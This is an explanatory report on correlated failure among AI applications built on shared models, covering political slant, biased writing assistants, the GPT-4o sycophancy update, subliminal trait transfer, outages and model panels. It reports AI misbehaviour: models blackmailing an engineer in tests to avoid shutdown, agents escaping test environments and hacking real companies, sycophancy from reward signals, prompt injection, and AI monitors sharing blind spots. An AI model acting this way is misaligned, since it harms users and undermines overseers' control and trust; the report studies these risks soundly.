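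The score for meaning is probably too high. Eight people rated pairs of answers, and their ratings often differed from the embedding scores. Their ratings were closer to those from a method that matches answers sentence by sentence, which still gave a fairly high score of 0.81.

### Do models share a political slant?

*PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of the eight models it tested leaned liberal. It put the models through role-played political situations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Those seven models each averaged between 19 and 39. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which averaged −8, but its scores varied too much to distinguish that average from neutral.

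Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked about specific decisions instead. Five chatbot set-ups (one from Mistral, one from Google and three from Anthropic) each scored 40 actions by the last four presidential administrations on their long-term effect on the United States, from −5 to +5. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. When two different set-ups scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only about 4% of comparisons.

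This agreement is ambiguous, like models' shared wrong answers. The chatbots may share a slant, or they may have learned from the same evidence and weighed it similarly, and there is no answer key to check them against. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, also helped choose the 40 actions.

### When a writing assistant has an opinion

A slant in an application matters more if it changes what people think. In an early test, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's slant affected both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey.

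Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later ran two larger experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about public questions while an assistant with a consistent bias suggested how to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved in the direction of the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, this happened to people of all political leanings, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent it. The suggestions also had more effect than reading prepared arguments. The researchers attribute this to people having, in effect, written the opinion themselves when they accept a suggestion.

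Conversation can have a similar effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people judged a set of moral situations, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with one that was not. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The second had no effect. Participants did not realise that the first was trying to persuade them, and found the two equally likeable and convincing. The sample is small, though, and people's views on punishment did not change.

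In all three studies, researchers made the AI biased on purpose. The results show what a biased application could do, but they don't measure the effect of a model's ordinary slant, which may well be smaller. The Associated Press's ban on "illegal immigrant" changed what newspapers printed and, slightly, what their readers thought, but there is no comparable evidence for AI yet.

The evidence from real documents is about originality rather than values. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of 5,700 confidential grant proposals and 131,000 US research awards from 2021 to 2025. The study linked growing AI use to more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects. AI may not account for all of this, because researchers who use it may differ from those who don't.

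### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented sudden change in a model's values lasted about four days. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

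The cause was how OpenAI rewarded the model during training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

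A made-up example shows how changing the weight given to each signal can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

The tests OpenAI required before a release missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as people tend to like being agreed with. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

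OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account concerns only GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes this as a custom version of the model. A company whose application used a separate version of GPT-4o would not have received the update, but any application that used ChatGPT's version would have. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a developer can change a model's values by accident and release the result, but it isn't evidence that such a change spread through other companies' products. It still reached a huge number of people. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by that July, according to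 Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*

### Changes that users aren't told about

Smaller changes often leave no public record, so researchers can find them only by asking the same questions repeatedly. Vasilyev questioned each chatbot twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026 and found three sudden changes that left little or no trace in what users saw. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff than usual, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. Mistral's judgments changed midway through the 30 days, at the same time as its chat service, and did not change back.

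The third case comes closest to showing one change in two places. Vasilyev used Claude Opus 5 at two settings for how much effort the model puts into an answer. Both settings gave noticeably more neutral judgments for five days in the week before Anthropic released the model's successor. But both settings are in one company's chatbot, and they are not separate applications with their own instructions and documents.

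Apart from these jumps, the judgments changed little. On the 11-point scale, a chatbot's scores 25 days apart differed on average by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than its scores one day apart, except at Mistral. Scores from two different chatbots on the same day usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

An earlier project, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. According to Vasilyev, it found that the models' answers changed both gradually and abruptly. Some of the abrupt changes coincided with known updates, while others remain unexplained.

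Replacing a model can have a similar effect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July and finds that the content of Grok's political answers changed significantly. The average no longer showed this change when the researchers counted refusals as neutral. They could not tell whether xAI had intended the change, and nobody can repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available.

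### Are successive models growing more alike?

Patel and colleagues found that answers from different developers' models became more similar over time, but how much depended on the requests. They tested 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, on two sets of open-ended requests, and compared only models from different developers that had come out at about the same time. When models listed creative uses for objects, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Both declines appeared regardless of how the researchers chose a model to represent each developer.

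Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. They also found that the families' answers became more alike in overall meaning, with the distance between families falling by 10%. But that distance rose by 10% when they compared answers sentence by sentence. Models from different families grew further apart on 14 of the 21 features that changed clearly.

Over the same period, each model's own answers became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 features that changed clearly. Qiu and colleagues tested mostly small models, but if the pattern holds for larger ones, applications that share a model will become more alike, while applications on different models may become less alike. Neither study measured values.

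There is less evidence for political drift. Vasilyev cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues (not the Nogueira whose team tested coding models), who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found a small shift to the right in all three, often around the time of a new release, and more hedging. The three rival chatbots may have shifted together because of a common cause in their training, or because they were responding to the same news.

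### How a trait passes from one model to another

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, which can pass values from one generation to the next. For example, if the older model's essays favour one side, the new model can learn to favour it too.

Traits can also pass between models through text that doesn't mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats, and might answer "Purrfect!" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues named this effect "subliminal learning". It appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

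Cloud and colleagues found that transmission depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A toy model with two adjustable values, a and b, that both start at 1 shows why this might matter. Its number sequences depend on a + b, and its fondness for cats depends on a. In the teacher, a has risen to 1.2, so its sequences reflect a total of 2.2. A student that starts with a total of 2 learns to match them by raising both values to 1.1. This also raises its fondness for cats, although it has seen only numbers. In an unrelated model, the values that produce number sequences may not affect its fondness for cats.

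This makes subliminal learning a greater concern between models in the same family than between competing companies' models. A company might have a model write thousands of harmless practice conversations and then fine-tune a copy of that model on them. Searching the conversations for objectionable opinions would not reveal a trait passed on this way.

The effect may also be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If so, it might not occur when a developer trains all of a model's parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results for GPT models hard to interpret.

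Training models on other models' output does not necessarily strengthen a political slant. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes chains of models in which each one trained on political tweets written by earlier models. The tweets stayed on political subjects but became less partisan, and a growing share were neutral. A chain like this would still change how applications frame politics, by removing strong opinions.

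### Does a trained value appear everywhere?

A change in a model's values may not show up in every application built on it. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures how training on people's preferences alters a model's stance on different topics. When the preferences favoured answers that took an opposing stance, one common training method made those answers 68 percentage points more likely on abortion, but only 10 points more likely on family and relationships. A second method produced increases of 35 and 25 points. The same preferences could therefore have a much larger effect on a debating app than on a parenting one.

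Some values do carry over widely. Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour in these tests to about zero, even though in the tests the model faced the dilemma itself. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved test scores, but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic's own summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed the engineer in this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

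In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An update that made a model more flattering might therefore affect a companion app, where people talk about their feelings, but not a tax assistant. Testing one application would then be a poor way to find out how the update had affected the others.

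### Drift across applications is still an inference

Researchers have measured drift in models and in chatbots that people use daily, but the models' developers ran those chatbots themselves. The claim that values drift together in other companies' applications is an inference from these results and from evidence that prompting often leaves a model's biases in place.

The study of the Associated Press suggests how to test the claim directly. Researchers would put the same value-laden questions to many applications before and after a model's update, and compare the applications that received the update with those that didn't. Applications that keep a fixed version of the model would make a good comparison group. The researchers would have to find out which model each application uses, and start before the update, because the old model may not be available afterwards.

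## Could a shared failure become a catastrophe?

A shared failure could become a catastrophe if five conditions held at once, and no known failure of a foundation model has met all of them. The nearest precedent is a faulty update to ordinary software from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world on the same day in July 2024. A catastrophe would be much worse. It might, for example, kill thousands of people or stop a country's payment system for weeks.

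### Five conditions

| Condition | What it means | What could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Many organisations rely on one model, or on models with the same weakness | They use models that fail differently |
| Common trigger | One event, such as an update or an attack, sets off the fault in many applications at about the same time | Few applications receive the input that causes the fault |
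| No review | Applications act on the model's output before anyone checks it | Someone who knows the subject reads the output |
| Knock-on effects | One organisation's failure disrupts others, including some that don't use the model | Organisations hold spare money, stock or time |
| Slow recovery | Nobody notices the fault for a long time, or there is no other way to do the work | Staff can do the work by hand |

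An invented example shows how much the later conditions matter. Suppose 2,000 companies use one model to prepare payments to their suppliers. A faulty update affects 60% of them, or 1,200. One in ten of those sends payments without a person checking, so 120 companies run out of cash. If each failing company brings down R others on average, and each of those brings down R more, the total is:

total = initial failures × (1 + R + R² + …) = initial failures / (1 − R)

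With R = 0.5, the 120 failures become 240. If half of the affected companies pay without checking and R is 0.9, the same fault among the same number of users causes 600 initial failures and 6,000 in total. That total is three times the number of companies that use the model. The formula works only while R is below 1. Above that, failures keep spreading until someone stops them or few companies are left to fail.

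The conditions may also tend to occur together. A company that wants to cut costs might stop checking the model's work and dismiss the staff who could do that work by hand. If 20% of companies have no review and 20% have no fallback, 4% lack both if the two are unrelated, but 20% lack both if the same companies made both cuts. Multiplying separate estimates for each condition could therefore make a catastrophe look much less likely than it is.

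Wide use is the easiest condition to meet, since a few developers receive most of what companies spend on models. Lack of review was far from universal in late 2025, when true agents were a minority of companies' AI systems. But lack of review matters most for agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an agent's failure can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to intervene.

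### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's software runs on its customers' computers and updates itself automatically. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed the Windows computers that installed it. Cueto (2026) reports in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the update disabled about 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed appointments.

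CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many computers could no longer stay on long enough to download the repaired version, and technicians had to restart them by hand. Most were working again within about a week.

All five conditions held to some degree in the CrowdStrike outage. Many large organisations used the software, and one update reached them all at once without anyone there approving it first. Passengers who had never heard of the company missed flights, and repairs took days. The damage was well short of a catastrophe, so meeting the conditions partly, or for a few days, is not enough to cause one.

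A fault in a model could be easier to fix than a crashed computer. OpenAI didn't have to send anyone to its customers' offices when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. But a fault in a model could also be much harder to notice, because a model that has started to underestimate the risk of certain loans still produces normal-looking reports. Restoring the old model would stop new mistakes but wouldn't recover the money that banks had already lent.

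### When models become unavailable

Several outages at AI companies have met the conditions of wide use and a common trigger. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and the service that connects applications to OpenAI's models failed or responded slowly for much of the day. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for several hours. Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both, even though the fault was not in either company's models.

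These outages were a nuisance for most users, who could wait or do the work themselves. The same interruption would matter more in a hospital that relied on a model to sort emergency patients, especially if its staff were out of practice. There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. A hospital's plan for staff to take over during an outage could therefore work less well each year.

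Governments can also make a model unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the reason as national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. Engineers could not have ended this interruption by repairing the models, because a government order caused it.

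The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" until officials had assessed it. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6, so the delay disrupted them less than a withdrawal would have. Still, the two cases show that one government can restrict rival developers' newest models within weeks of each other. A company that had chosen two American suppliers to reduce its risk would have been exposed to the same government's decisions through both.

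The effect on Anthropic's customers is unclear. The order concerned two models, so customers could presumably switch to an older Claude model or to another developer, perhaps with worse results. The withdrawal doesn't seem to have driven many businesses away for long, since a larger share of businesses in Ramp's payment records paid Anthropic in October than in April. But those records would not show whether products stopped working for an afternoon or teams spent weeks rewriting their prompts for another model.

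### Similar break-ins at rival companies

In 2026, AI models from at least four companies broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests by the models' developers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic considered this misaligned behaviour but found no attempt at concealment.

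Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Nobody has established a common cause. Developers train their models in similar ways, and rewarding a model for completing difficult tasks might make it ignore signs that it should stop. The testers may also have made similar mistakes, since a model can't attack a real company from a test environment that is properly cut off from the internet. The disclosures could have come close together because news of one incident led other companies to check their own records. Researchers could find out how much the models have in common by putting several companies' models through the same sealed test and comparing how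 often each attacks a target that appears to be real.

The incidents are good evidence that models from different developers can misbehave in similar ways when nobody reviews each action, but weaker evidence of correlated failure, because no single event is known to have triggered them all. The evidence for correlated failure would be stronger if one message or update had caused agents at all four companies to attack on the same day.

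Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face. When agents can pass on instructions or files, a fault in one may spread to others that would not have failed on their own.

### When financial firms or governments react alike

Financial firms that use similar models could all decide to sell at the same time. Suppose 100 investment funds each buy or sell one unit of a share, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. The typical gap between purchases and sales (the standard deviation) is:

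typical gap = √(n × [1 + (n − 1)r])

Here n is the number of funds and r is the correlation between any two funds' decisions. If the funds decide independently, the typical gap is 10 units, which other traders might easily absorb. With r = 0.5 it is 71 units, and with r = 1 all 100 funds are on the same side. A sudden fall in price then becomes new information for every model, and some may recommend selling again.

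Automated systems failed together before foundation models existed. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used similar statistical strategies lost heavily within a few days, apparently because one large fund's sales lowered the price of shares that the others also held. Prices soon recovered. The funds had written their own programs, so firms can act alike without sharing a model. Researchers would need to show how much a shared model adds to the risk.

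Regulators have warned about AI but have little direct evidence. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, listed correlated markets and dependence on a few suppliers among AI's possible dangers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board said authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. Recamara's *AI puts financial sector resilience under pressure, GRI forum finds* reports that a Canadian forum of financial executives, academics and public bodies similarly judged AI's risks to be fast-moving and potentially systemic. These are informed judgements about what could happen rather than measurements of firms' decisions.

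A loss of this kind also requires firms to let the models act. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of British financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure is two years old and counts a small tool the same as one that manages billions of pounds. Human approval would do little to prevent such a loss if every trader saw the same recommendation and had two minutes to decide.

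Governments could make the same mistake with higher stakes. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) imagines several governments using similar models to interpret another country's troop movements. The models all mistake minor exercises for war preparations, officials follow their advice, and each country's response seems to confirm the others' fears. Prue admits that the scenario is somewhat absurd.

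The best evidence that prue offers comes from war games in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision Making*. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and some chose nuclear strikes. This tendency is worrying if many governments use models that share it. But the models in the games made the decisions themselves, whereas real decisions would pass through officials, diplomats and rival intelligence agencies. The games also don't show that different models would misread the same event in the same way.

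### One weakness in many products

An attacker can look for a weakness that many applications share, so estimates of how often applications fail together by accident are a poor guide to how often they would in an attack. For example, a fault that appears once in 10 million ordinary requests does almost no harm until someone learns how to cause it every time.

Sharing a model can also make an attack worth the expense. Suppose finding a weakness in a model costs $100,000, and an attacker could steal $20,000 from each application that has it. Attacking one application would lose money, but attacking 50 would bring in $1 million. Small companies that would not be worth attacking individually could become targets because they use the same model as many others.

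Some attacks place harmful instructions in a website or database that an AI agent reads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these instructions can make the agent act against its user's wishes, and that they are hard to defend against because the developer doesn't control the text. If two products use the same model and read the same website, both could be exposed. The report also raises the possibility that separately developed models share vulnerabilities because they have come to process information in similar ways.

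A product's design limits what an attacker can gain. Tricking a shopping assistant into recommending the wrong shoes is much less serious than tricking an agent that can transfer money, even if both run on the same model. Attacks on models' safeguards also succeed less often than they used to, according to the safety report, but still fairly often.

Repairs may be slow even when a developer can change the model everywhere at once, because a change that blocks the attack might also break some applications built on the model. The safety report lists operational disruption as one reason faults are hard to fix after deployment.

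### Overseers with the same blind spots

AI companies and their customers increasingly use models to check other models' work. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases, and three models check it, each missing 10% of dangerous mistakes. If they miss mistakes independently, all three miss only 0.1% of them, and a dangerous mistake gets through in one case in 100,000. If half of each checker's misses come from a gap that all three share, a dangerous mistake gets through in at least one case in 2,000. Adding more checkers with the same gap can't bring the rate below that.

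Agreement among checkers can also hide the problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when every agent in a system makes the same mistake, the people in charge see several confident reviewers agree, as they would if the answer were right. The Australian research group calls this "monoculture collapse". It considered the problem largely theoretical in mid-2025, but later grew more concerned because researchers had found correlated errors in leaderboard tests. Those tests measure shared mistakes in answering questions, which may be more or less common than shared failures to notice an agent's misconduct.

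People don't always catch AI models' mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable opinion of AI. Employees who have to approve hundreds of outputs a day may therefore not stop a rare and plausible mistake.

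A shared failure could do the most harm among AI systems that help oversee a new model before its release. If these systems miss a dangerous tendency, every application built on the new model may inherit it. Later checks that rely on the same systems might miss it too.

Shared failure also affects the dispute about whether people could lose control of AI altogether. According to the safety report, some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others consider them implausible, partly because they expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. That argument is weaker if the monitors are AI systems with the same blind spots as the system they watch, and stronger if they include methods that work differently, such as a program that blocks access to certain files. No one has yet measured how often monitors and the models they watch share the blind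 spots that would matter in a loss of control.

### What worries insurers

Losses that occur together are riskier for an insurer than independent losses with the same expected cost. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of AI. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will very rarely pay more than twice that. If one shared model causes all of them, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. Swiss Re Institute's *sigma insights 01/2026* (2026) describes the growing reliance on a few cloud and AI companies as an "accumulation risk", the industry's term for many claims arising from one cause.

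Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen examined these risks in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. They interviewed 50 experts between July and September, then sorted AI risks into four groups by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Cueto describes the groups as ranging from limited losses that ordinary insurance can cover to systemic losses whose causes and scale are almost impossible to determine in advance. A risk can move from one group to another as companies adopt more AI or improve their controls.

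The study separates losses caused by a common supplier from losses caused by systems that behave alike. A supplier's outage is obvious, but people might notice similar behaviour only through a pattern of complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits at seemingly unconnected companies. Suppose five insurers' unrelated claims systems all undervalue the same kind of injury. Each insurer would see a few unhappy customers, and the pattern might appear only when a court or regulator compared the cases. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that such failures could spread across entire industries.

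Of the 50 experts, 36 were Zurich executives, so the study mostly reflects one company's concerns. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The interviews help identify ways things could go wrong, but they can't show how likely any of them is.

Zurich suggests watching the insurance market for early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable, such as higher premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions. By that test, insurers were not yet alarmed in the summer of 2026. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, rather than excluding it. Insurers could be wrong, since they have no past catastrophe of this kind to base prices on.

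Some evidence suggests that companies' risks are becoming more connected. Research by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, also cited by Cueto, found that Fortune 100 companies now report 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019, partly because of AI. This could mean that failures spread more easily, or that companies now describe their risks more thoroughly.

The two most recent International AI Safety Reports treat shared failure as a serious risk but offer little evidence of how it would unfold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a problem with one widely used model could harm finance, healthcare and other critical sectors, and found little research on predicting or preventing such failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, but describes the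 evidence from deployed systems as limited.

### How strong is the sceptical case?

Applications can respond differently even when they share a model. The coding agents built on GPT-4o often had different results on the same problem, and a company's own documents or rules may correct a mistake that others let through. A fault might therefore harm only some of the applications in a market, leaving the rest able to take over. These differences give less protection against an outage or withdrawal, which affects every application that calls the model.

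Developers have also noticed some serious faults quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little more than an hour, and OpenAI began to reverse its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But the known cases exclude faults that nobody has found yet, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

Suppose applications built on one model give 500 wrong answers about medicines a day, and one in a hundred causes a serious injury. That is five injuries a day, or about 1,800 a year, spread across many hospitals and countries. Each doctor would see an isolated accident. A shared failure could do great harm in this way even if nothing visibly went wrong on any single day and there were no knock-on effects between organisations.

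The best argument for the sceptics is that no catastrophe of this kind has occurred in about four years of widespread use. That rules out very high risks but is weak evidence against smaller ones. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20% a year, the chance of getting through four years without one would still be 41% (0.8⁴). At 5% a year, it would be 81%. The early years are also a poor guide to the present because few applications could act by themselves at the time.

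Smaller disasters might be a better guide, since they usually outnumber large ones. If AI applications were close to a catastrophic joint failure, we might expect to have already seen several failures on the scale of CrowdStrike's. The known cases, including the outages and the GPT-4o update, were much milder. This is evidence that the risk has been low so far.

A record of mild incidents is weaker evidence about the future if organisations come to depend more on each other's AI systems. In the formula for knock-on failures, raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total by a quarter, from 2 to 2.5 times the initial failures. Raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 increases the total elevenfold, from about 9 to 100 times. Years of mild incidents could therefore precede a severe one, even if dependence grew slowly and the models became no less reliable.

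## What reduces correlated failure, and at what cost?

The best-tested way to reduce correlated failure is to combine models that make different mistakes, which costs money and sometimes reduces accuracy. Researchers have also simulated using lotteries to allocate scarce places. Most other remedies are either proposals or ordinary software practices whose effect on shared AI faults is still unmeasured.

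| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several different models | Experiments on test questions and programs | Paying for every model |
| Training models to err differently | Mathematical proof | More training data |
| Lotteries for scarce places | Simulations, including some on real records | Some places go to weaker candidates |
| Fixed versions and staggered updates | Common in other software | Repairs arrive later |
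| Fallback to another model or to people | Common in other industries | Keeping the substitute ready |
| Disclosure, correction notices and shared incident reports | Mostly proposed, partly required by law | Paperwork, and clues for attackers |

### Programs written separately

Engineers tried to make software more reliable through variety long before foundation models existed. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978, several teams write the same program separately. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

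In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the specification with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

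Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs where two or more failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. About half of all the faults involved more than one program, and programs from the two universities often failed together. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing catches unusual mistakes and misses common ones.

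Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The two had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

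Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a group failed 131 times on average in the million tests, compared with 387 times for a single program. About two thirds of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, however, the average group would have failed less than once. Having people write three versions costs roughly three times as much as having them write one, but coding agents, which weren't available in 1986, can produce extra versions cheaply.

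### Do panels of different models work?

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared a panel of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B) with one model asked repeatedly. Each panel member attempted each problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer counted as the panel's. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the panel got 70% right. Asking one model 32 times and taking its most common answer got 43% right.

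Stronger models joining the panel could explain part of that gap. But when Liu compared panels of distinct models with repeated answers from one model of similar accuracy, the panels still did better by 12 to 17 percentage points on these problems. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Switching developers therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than switching to another model in the same family.

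A vote can't catch a mistake that every member makes. Liu calls the rate at which the whole panel agrees on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", and estimates it in the simplest case as:

floor = (chance that all M models are wrong) × sᴹ

Here s is the chance that a model, when wrong, picks the wrong answer that the other models also tend to pick. If all four models are wrong on 10% of questions and s is 0.8, all four give the same wrong answer on about 4% of questions. The measured floor was zero on the 30 competition problems, 3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14% on a broad multiple-choice test.

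Agreement is a good sign of a correct answer in some subjects but a poor one in others. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on problems from the MATH-500 test but only 77% of the time on the graduate-level science questions. A company would need to measure how often unanimous answers are right in its own work before accepting them unchecked.

Other tests have found that the best single model does at least as well as the whole panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong option often got the most votes. The nine-judge panel that Kohli studied scored 77.7% on one set of language questions, while its best member scored 84.2%. On another set, six of the nine judges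 each lowered the panel's accuracy.

Kohli tried giving more weight to the votes of accurate judges and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rate. The reliable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

These results are compatible with Liu's, because Liu mainly compared panels to repeated answers from one model, while Kohli compared them to their best member. Liu also found that a vote doesn't beat the best member when the models differ greatly in strength. But a company can identify the best model for its work only if it has enough questions with known answers. Without them, a panel protects it from choosing a bad model, and disagreement among the models shows which answers a person should check.

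A four-model panel can use fewer than four calls per problem. Liu also tried asking two models first and calling the other two only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem. On the harder competition problems, it averaged 3.2 calls.

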